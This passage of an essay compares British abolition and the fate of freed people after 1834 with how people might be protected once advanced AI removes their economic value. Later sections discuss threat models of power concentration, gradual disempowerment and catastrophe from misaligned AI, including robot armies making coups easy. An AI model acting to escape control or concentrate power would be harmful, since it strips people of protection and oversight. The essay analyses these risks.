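By the late 1820s women campaigners had organisations and money of their own. The Female Society for Birmingham paid for lecture tours, including two by Captain Charles Stuart for an Irish society. His tours produced the largest number of petitions that Ireland had ever sent to Parliament, signed by men and women. In May 1833 two Quaker women organised the largest single anti-slavery petition on record. It opposed Stanley's plan and collected 187,157 women's signatures in ten days.

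These women could not vote, so no MP would directly lose votes by ignoring them. If Parliament responded only to threats, their signatures should have been worthless, but the campaign's leaders clearly valued them. The women did, however, have influence through the money they could spend or withhold, and many lived with a voter or attended chapel with several. Their petition also arrived alongside thousands of others, some from men who had just helped to elect a third of the Commons, so nobody can measure its separate effect. Parliament refused the petition's request for freedom without apprenticeship.

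The women's campaign therefore shows that people without votes can help others a great deal when they can persuade voters. It doesn't show how much the women could have achieved if nobody in the country had been able to remove an MP.

### Did the campaigners owe their votes to fear?

Abolitionists believed that parliamentary reform would help them. Early in 1832 two leading Quaker campaigners, James Cropper and Joseph Sturge, argued that the movement should do nothing to endanger the Reform Bill, and the movement largely suspended its agitation while Parliament decided. If fear of revolution produced reform, it also produced part of the campaigners' influence over slavery.

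Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, whose theory of democratisation Garfinkel used, explain why fear might lead rulers to grant votes rather than money. The poor usually find it hard to organise a revolt, but riots occasionally show that they have overcome this difficulty. The rulers could then promise lower taxes or higher relief, but everyone would expect them to break the promise once the danger had passed. Giving people the vote is more credible because they can use it to defend their gains later.

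Aidt and Franck tested the theory with the Swing riots, in which farm labourers burned haystacks and broke threshing machines across much of England in 1830–31. Most of the riots fell between two general elections, the second of which, in 1831, was in effect a referendum on reform. Aidt and Franck counted how many of 2,818 riots occurred within ten kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. They then compared these counts with the share of seats that pro-reform candidates won, allowing for how each place had voted before.

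Constituencies with more riots nearby moved further towards reform. In the simplest comparison, the riots account for about half of the reformers' gains in England between 1830 and 1831. But places that rioted might have differed politically in ways not recorded in the data. Aidt and Franck therefore also predicted the number of riots near each constituency from its travel time from Sevenoaks in Kent. The riots had spread along the roads from there, and travel time should have had little to do with local opinion on reform. This method gave estimates two to five times as large, enough to explain the reformers' whole gain.

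Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, disputes the result. He argues that the larger estimates appear because the analysis ignores that the effect of riots varied by place and did not rise linearly with their number. After accounting for this, he finds no good historical support for the claim that the riots got the Reform Bill passed, or that fear of revolution made voters choose the Whigs.

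Aidt and Franck reached a more mixed conclusion in a later paper, *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), which studied the Commons vote of March 1831, when the reform bill survived by 302 votes to 301. They found that violent unrest in towns had some influence on how MPs voted, while rural riots had none. Petitions and peaceful meetings mattered more than fear of violence. MPs also voted out of self-interest, and those from counties that would gain seats were more likely to support the bill. Because the majority was a single vote, any of these influences could have decided the result.

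Fear of revolution still seems to have played a real part. Lord Grey, the prime minister, told the Lords in November 1830 that he meant his reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". When the bill was close to collapse in May 1832, unrest spread through the industrial towns, and the king gave way and promised to create enough new peers to pass it. The pattern may extend beyond Britain. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats of revolution led to reform elsewhere in nineteenth-century Europe and later in Africa.

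Most of the people who frightened the government did not gain from its fear. The Swing rioters could not vote before the reform of 1832 or after it. The new voters in the towns were householders with enough property to seem safe, and they included many of the chapel-goers and shopkeepers who campaigned against slavery. Their political voice depended partly on their property and skill at organising, and partly on the danger posed by poorer people. If those poorer people had been harmless, petitions and party interest might still have brought reform, but Grey would have had one less argument for it.

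### When the defenders lose their leverage too

In Britain, then, people with leverage used it on behalf of people with much less. Advanced AI could weaken both groups at once. In the earlier worked example, which uses invented numbers, concern was worth £2, the threat of revolt £3 and the campaigners' pressure £3, against a cost of £7. Without the campaigners' pressure, the total would have fallen from £8 to £5, which is less than the cost. Without the threat of revolt as well, it would have fallen to £2. Anyone who treats the campaign of 1833 as proof that a group without leverage will be safe assumes that the group will find defenders who still have leverage.

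A good reply is that a Yorkshire shopkeeper with a vote was powerful compared with an enslaved worker in a Jamaican cane field. He could have used his influence to ask for cheaper bread, but he used some of it to help strangers overseas. On this view, much of K is also moral concern, held by ordinary citizens instead of ministers. The campaign is then strong evidence that people with some power will sometimes use it to help people who have none.

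But that evidence comes from a country where hundreds of thousands of people held such a share. If power over advanced AI were spread as widely, the shopkeeper's example would be encouraging. If only a few people held that power, the closer precedent would be 1807, when a small elite ended the slave trade with little visible outside pressure, then left slavery in place until a much larger public made it hard to keep.

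## What freed people received after 1834

The people Parliament freed still had to live among planters, magistrates and colonial assemblies that had mostly opposed freeing them. The 1833 vote shows that a powerful country was willing to protect people with little leverage, and the next thirty years show how well it protected them and which protections lasted.

### Apprenticeship

Under apprenticeship, field workers owed their former owners up to 45 hours of unpaid work a week in return for their keep, including food or land to grow it on. Apprentices could work for wages in their remaining time, and could buy their way out early at a price that local valuers set. Antigua and Bermuda skipped apprenticeship and freed everyone at once. According to EuropeNow's *Damon's Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery*, 29 of the 31 MPs who owned Caribbean plantations voted for the Act, so they can't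 have expected its terms to ruin them.

The power to punish apprentices passed from their owners to stipendiary magistrates, salaried officials appointed by the British government, who also heard apprentices' complaints. Jamaica had about 60 of them, according to King's Collections' *The apprenticeship system*. They were badly paid, had large districts to cover, and often had nowhere to stay overnight but a planter's house. *A Mighty Experiment* (Griffith-Hughes, 2003), a study of apprenticeship in Jamaica, finds that planters frequently won them over. A Jamaican master could be fined at most £3 for injuring an apprentice, and the money went to the island's treasury.

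British campaigners who visited Jamaica reported that in two years magistrates had punished 60,000 apprentices with about 250,000 lashes and imposed 50,000 other punishments. Many of these involved the treadmill, a revolving cylinder with steps that prisoners had to keep climbing. The 1833 Act banned the flogging of women, but workhouse staff flogged them on the treadmill.

Planters also withdrew customary benefits that no law had listed, such as salt fish, cooks for the field gangs and watchmen to guard the plots where workers grew their food. Jamaica's attorney general advised that apprentices were still entitled to these things. The planters obtained the opposite opinion from his predecessor, who was a planter himself, and the government let them follow it.

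Children under six were free, but their mothers had to feed them in the little time their unpaid work left. Section 13 of the Act (Irish Statute Book) allowed a magistrate to bind a destitute child to the mother's master until the child turned 21. Mothers in Jamaica refused to let their children be bound, despite great hardship. *The West Indies in 1837* (Sturge and Harvey, 1838) described very high mortality among young children in Barbados since 1834.

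The accounts of one Antiguan estate show what freedom could mean for people who could not work. In the last years of slavery, the estate supported 108 people, including 41 field workers, 15 infants and 8 people too old to work, at a cost of £1,361 a year in local currency. In 1836 it spent £858, nearly all of it on wages and medical care for labourers, and about £21 on three pensioners. The campaigners who collected these figures wanted to show that free labour was cheaper, so they may have picked a favourable example. But part of the saving evidently came from no longer feeding people whose work the estate didn't want, which left their families to support them.

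### Why it ended two years early

In 1836 a Commons committee decided that apprenticeship was working well enough to continue. Joseph Sturge, the Quaker campaigner, went to the West Indies with three colleagues to check. In Jamaica he met James Williams, a young apprentice who described being flogged and put on the treadmill. Williams's account, published in 1837, named people and places, so officials could investigate it. The Colonial Office ordered an inquiry, which confirmed many of his claims.

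The campaigners then returned to the petitions, delegates and large public meetings that had worked in 1833. On 30 March 1838 the Commons still refused to end apprenticeship that year, by 269 votes to 205, according to The Spectator's *Postscript*. Sir Edward Sugden argued that ending it early would break a contract, because the apprentices' labour was part of the planters' compensation. A speaker in Hansard's *Apprenticeship in the Colonies* replied that Britain had paid its £20 million in full and the apprentices had done their work, but the planters had not met their own obligations.

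Parliament first tried to regulate apprenticeship. An Act of April 1838, reproduced in *Legislation on the slave trade*, restored the customary allowances, banned the treadmill for women and let governors free apprentices whose masters had treated them cruelly. In May the campaigners carried a motion for immediate freedom by 96 votes to 93. The Spectator's *News of the Week* reported that ministers had sat silent through the debate and then announced that they would oppose any attempt to carry out the motion.

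The colonial legislatures ended apprenticeship. Barbados acted on 16 May, six days before the Commons vote, and Jamaica followed in June. Griffith-Hughes says Jamaica's Assembly wanted to stop the Colonial Office from interfering in the island's affairs. The legislatures also had reason to fear unrest, because domestic workers were due for release on 1 August and field workers might not have accepted two more years of unpaid labour while others went free. Trinidad's governor met angry crowds when he toured the island to explain the difference in release dates. British campaigners and Caribbean workers had again put pressure on the planters together, and the planters still needed people to cut their cane.

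### No compensation, land or vote

Freed people received no compensation and no land. Families had long passed down their provision grounds, the plots where they grew food, as if they owned them, but the estates held the legal title. In 1836 Lord Glenelg, the colonial secretary, advised governors to price Crown land beyond the reach of people without capital, to keep them working for wages. Voting depended on property, and in the early 1860s fewer than 2,000 of Jamaica's roughly 440,000 people could vote.

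Glenelg wanted legal equality for freed people and asked governors to look for colonial laws that discriminated against them, but he also wanted to keep them from buying land. Thomas Holt's *The Problem of Freedom* (1992) tries to explain how he could want both. Holt argues that British officials thought of freedom as the freedom to sell one's labour, and expected freed people to want more goods and work harder for them. When many Jamaicans preferred small farms of their own, officials became more inclined to blame the Jamaicans' race than to question this theory. Blackwell's summary of the book contrasts the individual freedom at stake in the revolt of 1831–32 with the freedom of a whole society at stake in Jamaica's labour rebellion of 1938.

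Griffith-Hughes blames the planters more. She argues that they might have kept their workers by treating them well during apprenticeship, but their coercion drove people off the estates. She also thinks that after losing the American colonies, British governments were unwilling to overrule a local legislature except in extreme cases. In 1839 Jamaica's Assembly refused to do business in protest at a British law on its prisons, and ministers proposed to suspend it. Their bill survived in the Commons by only five votes, the government resigned, and nobody tried again for a generation.

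### Rents, contracts and Indian workers

After August 1838, planters began charging rent for the cottages and grounds that workers had used for years. Some charged more to tenants who did not work regularly on the estate, or evicted them and their families. Colonial assemblies passed vagrancy laws that let the authorities jail people without regular work. They also made it a crime for labourers to break a work contract. Officials expelled settlers from Crown land and sometimes burned their crops, and high taxes and minimum plot sizes kept many people from buying land legally.

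Some abolitionists had expected legal punishment to replace the owner's whip. In an advertisement of 1833, the Anti-Slavery Society proposed to replace "the private cart-whip" with "the magisterial tread-mill". The Society's point was that public courts would be fairer than angry owners. But in much of the Caribbean the planters were the local magistrates, so freed people often came before a judge who wanted to employ them at low wages.

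Planters also looked for workers abroad. John Gladstone, who owned plantations in British Guiana, arranged the first shipments of indentured labourers from India, which arrived in May 1838. His son William had spoken for the planters in the Commons that March. Abolitionists protested, and the authorities in India stopped the emigration in 1839 but allowed it to resume a few years later. Further campaigns failed to end it. Through colonial taxes, freed people helped pay to bring in workers who would compete with them.

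Freed people lost another protection from 1846, when Parliament began to phase out the colonies' advantage in the sugar duties. The higher duties on foreign sugar had cost British consumers about £60 million since 1835, three times the compensation of 1833. Most of the benefit went to the planters, but it helped them to pay wages. Parliament made the change in the same summer that it repealed the Corn Laws, which had taxed imported grain. Abolitionists could not agree on a response, because many of them also believed in free trade. By 1865 Jamaica produced half as much sugar as in 1834.

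### Families, villages and wages

No owner could now sell a child away from its parents or take a woman's baby as property. Many women gave up or reduced field work and spent the time on their families, their own crops and market trading. People could change employer or leave a district. Many unmarried couples married.

Baptist missionaries, including William Knibb, bought land and resold it in small plots to their congregations, partly because planters would not sell to Black buyers. These settlements became known as free villages. In Jamaica, the number of registered holdings under ten acres rose from fewer than 1,000 in 1840 to more than 20,000 in 1845, though better record-keeping may explain some of the increase. In a dispatch later read out in Parliament and recorded in Hansard, former governor Sir Henry Barkley compared the hill settlements to Swiss villages and wrote of thousands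 of well-cultivated plots.

The evidence on survival is also encouraging. Jamaica's enslaved population had shrunk after imports of captives ended, but the island's population grew from about 377,000 in 1844 to 441,000 in 1861, despite a severe cholera epidemic and only modest immigration.

Wages did not fall with the price of sugar. Dippel, Greif and Trefler (2020), in *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, compared 14 British sugar colonies from 1838 to 1913. They argue that a plantation worker's pay depended on how well he could live without the plantation, so planters lobbied to have smallholders evicted and jailed. They found that where changes beyond the planters' control made it easier to live outside the estates, planters lost power, the authorities imprisoned fewer people and farm wages rose. Less coercion accounts for most of the rise. UCLA Anderson Review reports that wages in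 Grenada, where people turned to cocoa and other crops, rose 38% more over the period than in Barbados, where plantations still dominated.

*The Rents From Trade and Coercive Institutions* (Dippel, Greif and Trefler, 2014), an earlier version of the study, links coercion to sugar prices. When prices collapsed, planters became weaker and coercion eased, which offset the fall in demand for labour. This complicates the leverage argument, because employers' declining need for workers helped some of them. These workers benefited because they could feed themselves from land and sell the surplus. Where planters controlled nearly all the land, workers had no such compensation when demand for sugar fell.

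### Morant Bay

Averages over 75 years do not show how hard life was in Jamaica in the early 1860s, after floods, droughts, epidemics and the decline of sugar. In 1865 the Assembly proposed whipping people caught taking sugar cane for their own use, and binding offenders under sixteen as apprentices. According to The National Archives' *The Morant Bay Rebellion, October 1865*, the Anti-Slavery Society asked the colonial secretary to veto the bills and warned that they might drive people to riot.

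The October riot had more local causes, including evictions from disputed land and distrust of the courts. Magistrates at Morant Bay, in the east of the island, issued a warrant for Paul Bogle, a Native Baptist preacher, for helping a man escape arrest. On 11 October Bogle led hundreds of people to the courthouse. Some in the crowd threw stones, and the militia opened fire. The crowd then burned the courthouse and killed fifteen people who were defending it or sheltering inside.

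Governor Edward Eyre declared martial law and sent troops, who met no organised resistance. Over the next few weeks, his forces killed 469 Black Jamaicans, flogged 600 and burned 1,000 houses. One soldier wrote of finding cedar tables, fine china and carved mahogany beds in a village called Somerset, and thought its people lived more comfortably than people in England. His column burned all but three of its houses. Eyre also had George William Gordon, a mixed-race Assembly member who was critical of him, taken to Morant Bay from Kingston, where martial law did not apply. A court-martial convicted Gordon on flimsy evidence, and he was hanged.

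Much of the British public at first sympathised with Eyre, partly because the Indian rebellion of 1857 had hardened opinion. As details arrived, petitioners demanded his removal. A Royal Commission called the burning of houses "wanton and cruel" but approved of how quickly Eyre had acted. History Revealed's *Jamaica's Morant Bay Rebellion* describes a Jamaica Committee of abolitionists, lawyers and writers who denounced him, while Thomas Carlyle and Charles Dickens took his side. Charles Buxton, whose father had led the campaign for emancipation, asked the Commons to compensate the victims' families. No court ever convicted Eyre, and although the government dismissed him, it later paid his legal costs and gave him a pension.

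The authorities in Jamaica killed about as many people after the rising of 1831 as after the rising of 1865. The earlier news helped to end slavery within two years, because a large movement was already demanding one simple law and an election was coming. In 1866 Eyre's critics were divided over whether to prosecute him, and no single vote in Parliament could have given Jamaicans fair courts, secure land and decent wages.

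The rebellion also led to the end of Jamaica's elected Assembly. The biographical sketch *Edward John Eyre* says Eyre persuaded its members to abolish it and hand power to the Crown. Few Black Jamaicans could vote, and the Assembly had passed many of the laws they hated. But men like Gordon had begun to win seats, and that route to power was now closed. Jamaica did not have universal adult suffrage until 1944.

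### What lasted and what lapsed

| Protection | What it took to maintain | Outcome by 1866 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on owning and selling people | Courts had to reject any claim to own a person | Lasted |
| Control over family life | Employers and officials had to leave families alone | Lasted |
| Smallholdings | Courts had to uphold titles to land | Mostly lasted, though troops burned many homes in 1865 |
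| Customary food and lighter work for mothers | Planters had to give up goods and labour | Lapsed from 1834, despite the Act of April 1838 |
| Fair labour and vagrancy laws | London had to overrule colonial assemblies | Patchy, and weak after 1839 |
| Protected market for colonial sugar | British consumers had to pay higher prices | Phased out from 1846 |

One explanation for this pattern is that the British public lost interest. After 1838 the movement had no single demand to organise elections around, and its later campaigns against indentured labour and cheap slave-grown sugar failed. But the ban on owning people survived this loss of interest, and Eyre went unpunished despite the public outcry over Morant Bay. Public attention mattered most for protections that somebody had to keep enforcing against people who gained by evading them.

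The cost of each protection explains more. The ban on slavery required almost no spending after 1838, while the sugar duties cost consumers millions every year until Parliament gave them up. But money was not the only consideration. Britain kept paying for naval patrols against the slave trade, which were cheap compared with the duties. Overruling Jamaica's vagrancy laws would have cost the Treasury very little, but ministers rarely did it because they would have had to quarrel with the Assembly.

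Freed people also defended some of these gains themselves. Planters could not easily force women back into the fields or empty the hill villages, and they still needed willing workers at harvest. If nobody had wanted freed people's labour, their refusal to work for a bad employer would not have hurt him.

An income that depends on other people's goodwill looks more like the sugar duties or the salt fish than the ban on slavery, because someone has to keep giving something up to provide it. The recipients might keep their legal freedom, as freed people did, while the payments shrank. They would be safer with property that produced its own income, but the people of Somerset's property did not protect them from the governor's troops. Britain kept its 1833 promise of £20 million to slave owners more fully than its other financial promises of that year. The owners had powerful friends in Parliament,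 and they received the money as a lump sum, so no later Parliament had to vote for it.

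## Who would protect people if nearly everyone lost economic value

The shopkeepers and chapel-goers who campaigned against slavery had trades, customers and sometimes votes, and the planters could not take these away. Advanced AI would remove the economic part of that independence from most people at about the same time. The public, which once defended the enslaved, would then need protection itself and would have to seek it from whoever still had power.

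### The public changes places

| Role | British abolition | A society with advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who need protection | About 800,000 enslaved people in the colonies | Nearly everyone who lives by working |
| Their defenders | Voters, petitioners and missionaries | The same public with less leverage, and any sympathetic owners, officials or AI systems |
| People who pay | Taxpayers, sugar buyers, merchants and shippers | Owners of capital |
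| People who decide | Ministers and members of Parliament | Officials and the people who control AI systems |
| Main opponents | The West India interest | Owners who would have to pay, and rivals for land and energy |

In 1833 Parliament bought off the slave owners with £20 million charged to taxpayers, most of whom had no vote. If wages disappeared, almost all taxable income would belong to people who own land, machines and shares, so nobody would have enough money to buy off the owners of AI. The people who own these assets would also probably have the most influence over the government.

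In other ways the public would start from a stronger position than the enslaved did. Most people in rich democracies have votes, legal rights and some property, and they would be campaigning for their own families rather than strangers. They can still use this power. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) reports that unions in California said they had gathered more than 1.5 million signatures for a ballot measure to impose a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed the tax but urged fellow Democrats not to ignore the anger behind it.

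People in countries without leading AI companies would be worse off. Noreena Hertz, an honorary professor at University College London, asks in Arab News who would fund their incomes if local jobs disappeared while the profits went to California, Seattle or Shenzhen. Like enslaved people in Jamaica, they would have no vote in the countries that held the money. British abolition is most relevant to them, and its lesson is mixed, because Britain spent heavily to free people overseas but gave them no income afterwards.

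### What being needed has prevented

David Duvenaud thinks economic need has been the main restraint on governments. He told 80,000 Hours that even North Korea's rulers have to feed their farmers and soldiers, and that he would not be very afraid of a government run by machines if people were still indispensable to it. He believes Canadian health officials would have preferred longer pandemic lockdowns, and that the government ended them because it needed people back at work. In his other Canadian example, protesting truckers could occupy the capital for weeks because they had trucks, which they would not have if freight were automated.

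He also expects people without jobs to become a political problem. If everyone lived on a basic income from a fixed budget, each group could gain only at the expense of others, and many people would therefore spend their free time agitating for a larger share. A government under that pressure would be tempted to restrict protest and movement, and doing so would no longer reduce economic output.

Being needed protects people less than this suggests. Jamaican planters needed enslaved workers and still worked many of them to death. Duvenaud mentions Cambodia as perhaps the worst case of a government killing its own population. The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of a fifth of Cambodians or more while depending on them to grow its rice. A ruler who needs workers has reason to keep enough of them alive, but he may still treat them terribly. People in rich democracies have been safer because employers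 had to compete for them and politicians had to win their votes. Advanced AI would directly remove only the first of these protections.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes how the second might disappear too, as a worst case rather than a forecast. Like Garfinkel, he argues that elites accepted democracy partly to prevent unrest, and that AI would make unrest less likely and less damaging. He cites research on China, where local governments responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, which reduced it.

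Carvalho also thinks taxes would become harder to collect. Today a family that owns a car factory sells cars, pays tax on the profits and hires cooks and gardeners, who pay tax on their wages. If the family converted the factory to make robots that grew its food and ran its household, it would sell nothing and employ nobody, leaving no transactions to tax. *The benevolence of the butcher*, an essay from 2023, describes a similar scenario on a larger scale, in which perhaps 10,000 owners of automated industry trade with one another and leave everyone else to fend for themselves.

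Such owners might also stop caring about other people. A feudal lord was often harsh, but he lived among stewards, clerks and blacksmiths and owed them certain things by custom. Carvalho fears that a family served entirely by machines would lose any sense of belonging to the same society as other people. In the protection condition, m (the weight the powerful give to the group's welfare) would then fall along with the group's leverage.

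British abolition supports only part of this fear. Most campaigners had never met the people they wanted to free, so people can care about strangers far away. But the campaigners had help from witnesses such as William Knibb and James Williams, who could travel and speak to large audiences. James Blair, an MP who owned more than a thousand people in Berbice, lived as far from them as the campaigners did, and the distance probably made it easier for him to live on their work. Like Blair, owners of AI would have a financial reason to ignore such witnesses.

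### Norway and Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia and Norway give some idea of how governments treat citizens whose work they need less because they have oil. According to Duvenaud, the Saudi state gets most of its wealth from oil and pays the princes' many relatives to do undemanding jobs. They live well, but anyone who makes trouble for the crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, can expect at least to lose their job. Norway already had a strong democratic government when it found oil, and that government has so far kept its commitment to share the money.

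Saudi Arabia is awkward evidence for both sides. Its rulers support many citizens whose work they hardly need, so losing economic value does not have to mean destitution. Roughly two in five residents are foreigners, who do much of the country's work and get far less of the oil money, so the state treats many people it needs worse than many it hardly needs. A defender of the leverage argument could answer that citizens might overthrow the monarchy, whereas the state can deport foreign workers. Either way, the support depends on obedience, and the government can withdraw it from one critic without reducing anyone else's.

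Norway is the more attractive model. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, the blogger Scott Alexander quotes another writer's best-case scenario for life after automation, a much richer and more unequal Norway where nobody can rise by working. But Norway is a single case, and its government still needs its people to work, pay taxes and serve in the police and army. It shows only that an established democracy can receive a large oil income without giving up elections or its welfare state.

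Saudi Arabia was already a monarchy and Norway already a democracy when the oil money arrived, and both stayed that way. If AI wealth works the same way, the institutions a country has when the money arrives will matter a great deal, and citizens of today's democracies have some reason for hope.

### Would anyone keep control?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson agrees with the pessimists that states would have less incentive to serve citizens whose labour had no value, and that power might concentrate among a fairly small number of capital owners, executives and officials. But if AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its owners want, he doubts that the process would continue until no human had any power.

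Davidson's economic argument is that somebody must receive the income that machines produce. If AI systems can't own anything, all of it goes to the humans who own them. If AI systems do earn wages, those wages may fall to the cost of running them, because it is easy to build more. If the wages stay high, people can tax them at more than 50%. His political argument is that truthful AI assistants would warn the few dozen people in charge of the leading AI companies and governments that they were about to lose everything, and that this group would be small enough to agree on a response. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

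Jan Kulveit, one of the writers Davidson was criticising, replied that formal ownership can become meaningless. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has hardly any say over it. Kulveit expects AI systems to serve institutions, such as a ministry or a company, rather than the people who nominally run them. Another reader objected that English kings did not lose power gradually and without noticing. Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed. Owners of AI would probably also notice if they were losing control, though they might still fail to prevent it, as Charles did.

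For ordinary people, Davidson's conclusion is only partly reassuring. If some humans keep control, others can still appeal to them, and British abolition offers some evidence about how human rulers respond. But a few dozen people in control would be much more like the ministers of 1807 than the electorate of 1832, and they might not need anyone's cooperation. Duvenaud points out that the hard part of a coup today may be convincing commanders and soldiers to accept it. Someone with administrator access to an army of robots would not have to convince them.

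Alexander is more optimistic about elections. He thinks governments will have many chances to insist that AI systems obey them over the companies that build them, or that several companies might be strong enough to stop any one of them from overthrowing the state. In either case, democracy could continue, and voters who tolerate billionaires as a source of economic growth might tax them heavily once machines had taken over that role. He considers this outcome pretty likely, but it depends on the officials who command those systems continuing to hold elections they could lose.

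### What it would cost to support everyone

In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander (2026) argues that well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear ending up in a permanent underclass would be fine even if a few oligarchs captured everything. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give 10% of his wealth to people who have less. Alexander jokes that, in the worst case, the people he is reassuring would own a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

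In *Open Thread 415*, Alexander set out the arithmetic behind the joke. If output grows a hundredfold and the population stays the same, today's average income will be 1% of the new average. Redistributing 1% of output would then give everyone today's average income. By his figures, Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government.

| Output compared with today | Share needed to give everyone today's average income | Years to get there if output grows 30% a year |
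|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 3 |
| 4 times | 25% | 5 |
| 10 times | 10% | 9 |
| 100 times | 1% | 18 |

The growth rate in the last column is only an assumption, and it is far above anything a large economy has sustained. Even at that rate, the early years would be hard, because an economy that had only doubled would have to hand over half its output. Alexander acknowledges that people whose occupations disappear first may have a very bad time before growth catches up. The averages also hide large differences between countries. Americans now have about six times the world's average income, so giving everyone today's average American income would take about 6% of world output after hundredfold growth.

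Even 1% is not trivial compared with what Britain gave up. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign against the slave trade cost about 1.8% of national income a year. Supporting everyone would cost the same share once output had grown 56-fold. To match the 0.14% that the British government spent directly, output would have to grow about 700-fold. A society with advanced AI could therefore eventually support everyone for a smaller share of its income than Britain sacrificed, but it would have to keep paying for as long as there were people to support.

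A small share of income can still be a large sum. In the protection condition, C is an amount of money, and a given living standard costs the same whether the payer is rich or extremely rich. Growth makes support more likely only if the rich come to care less about each additional dollar. That is plausible for people who want houses and holidays, because they eventually run out of things to buy, but less plausible for people who want to win an arms race or settle other solar systems, because they can always use more money.

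Private giving does have one advantage over abolition, which is that it doesn't need a majority. Campaigners needed one in Parliament because planters could go on owning people until the law stopped them. But if people who received a tenth of all income gave away a tenth of it, they would cover the whole 1% even if nobody else gave anything. The others would only have to leave the recipients in peace.

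### Dearer land and less generous rivals

The 1% figure assumes that food, housing and heating don't become more expensive relative to other things. It would be too low if people eventually had to compete with machines for land and energy, as Duvenaud fears.

Suppose that people now spend a fifth of their income on land and energy, including what goes into their food. If the price of both rose as fast as output, then after hundredfold growth the same land and energy would take 20% of output, instead of the 0.2% they would take at today's prices. Everything else people buy today would take another 0.8%. Supporting everyone would therefore cost about 21% of output, and a generous minority could no longer pay for it alone. If land and energy became only ten times more expensive, the total would be just under 3%. The cost argument therefore depends much more on these prices than on how rich the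 society becomes.

When Rob Wiblin suggested leaving people half the Earth, Duvenaud asked who would make that promise. He compared people to monkeys in a jungle beside a growing city. A single government might decide to protect the jungle, but without one, whoever lives next to the last few trees has a strong reason to clear them. He added that property taxes already do something similar to people by pushing some old people out of houses that are bigger than they need.

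Competition could also put generous companies and countries at a disadvantage. Suppose two companies each earn 30% a year on their capital and reinvest whatever they don't give away. If one gives away 1% of its income and the other gives nothing, the generous company will be 95% as large as its rival after twenty years. If it gives away 21%, it will be only 37% as large. The lower cost would matter only between very closely matched rivals, but at the higher cost, a company or country that supported people could soon be overpowered by one that didn't. Davidson replies that there are few enough leading companies and states for them to agree on common rules, and that aligned AI would help them do so.

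Owners could also avoid much of the cost of support without ending it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a paper on the economics of full automation, points out that capital owners would have an incentive to lobby for a basic income that grew more slowly than output. If land prices rose 2% a year faster than the basic income, the payment would buy only half as much land after thirty-five years.

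### What the newly rich have promised

Some people getting rich from AI have already said what they plan to do with the money. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, put their stock at about $99 billion in October. A month later, Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, valued the pledge at $112 billion. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund if its stockholders agree, according to Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the largest charitable organisations in the world.

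The founders have pledged a far larger share of their wealth than Alexander's argument requires. But if they divided the $112 billion among everyone on Earth now, each person would get only about $14. Sataua reports that the company's filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable. The pledge's value also rises and falls with the share price. In October, AI companies had not yet settled who would benefit from their plans or who would choose the beneficiaries.

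The founders may be unusual, too. According to NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*, Amodei complains that many wealthy people, especially in technology, see philanthropy as fraudulent or useless, an attitude he calls "cynical and nihilistic". Nobody knows which kind of person will own most of the wealth. Fortune (2026) also quotes his suggestion that companies might go on paying employees long after they stop adding economic value. This would help people who already worked at successful companies, much as Saudi government jobs help relatives of the princes.

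Hertz says that asking AI's owners to make society more equal is like asking Victorian mill owners to invent the welfare state. The comparison is slightly unfair to mill owners. Industrialists in Parliament tended to vote against slavery, and the cotton manufacturer John Fielden pleaded for years on behalf of the handloom weavers. But Fielden never persuaded the Commons to act, and industrialists had little to lose from emancipation, whereas AI's owners would have to pay most of the cost of making society more equal.

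Private generosity could also fade, as it did during the Irish famine, when the Queen's second appeal raised less than a fifth as much as the first. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) describe how giving might last without legal enforcement. Robot owners who valued one another's cooperation could each make a yearly payment to the rest of the population, knowing that the others would stop cooperating with anyone who didn't. They add that nobody, to their knowledge, proposes relying on this arrangement, because a shock or a new bargain among the rich could end it.

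Trammell and Ho are more hopeful about governments. They point out that essentially every developed country supports many old, disabled and destitute people whose labour employers don't value highly. This is good evidence that people can be safe without being economically useful. But old people vote, and most younger voters expect to be old one day, which helped to win the British pension of 1908. Someone who owned enough robots to look after him for life would have less reason to care whether the state supported anyone.

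The number of people whose generosity matters might also shrink. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that once machines can replace workers, capital accumulation by the rich will make incomes increasingly unequal. All these forecasts assume that today's owners will keep their property. *On owning galaxies* attributes that belief to a lack of imagination. If property rights do collapse, a pledge of shares in an AI company will be worth nothing.

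### Sympathy for AI systems

Duvenaud also worries that people who might have defended the public will come to care more about AI systems. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it tried to retire an older model, GPT-4o, but gave in after an outcry from the many users who had formed intense attachments to it. He sees this as an early example of people demanding resources for an AI system. He admits that nobody lost power, since the users got what they wanted. But he expects later systems to be more persuasive and charismatic, and he can imagine a society that treats a request to favour humans as a form of bigotry.

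Caring about machines need not make someone care less about people, but the two would compete for resources. If the powerful believed that the energy keeping one person alive could give good lives to thousands of artificial minds, they would count those lives as part of C, the cost of protecting the person. They could then refuse support without having become more selfish.

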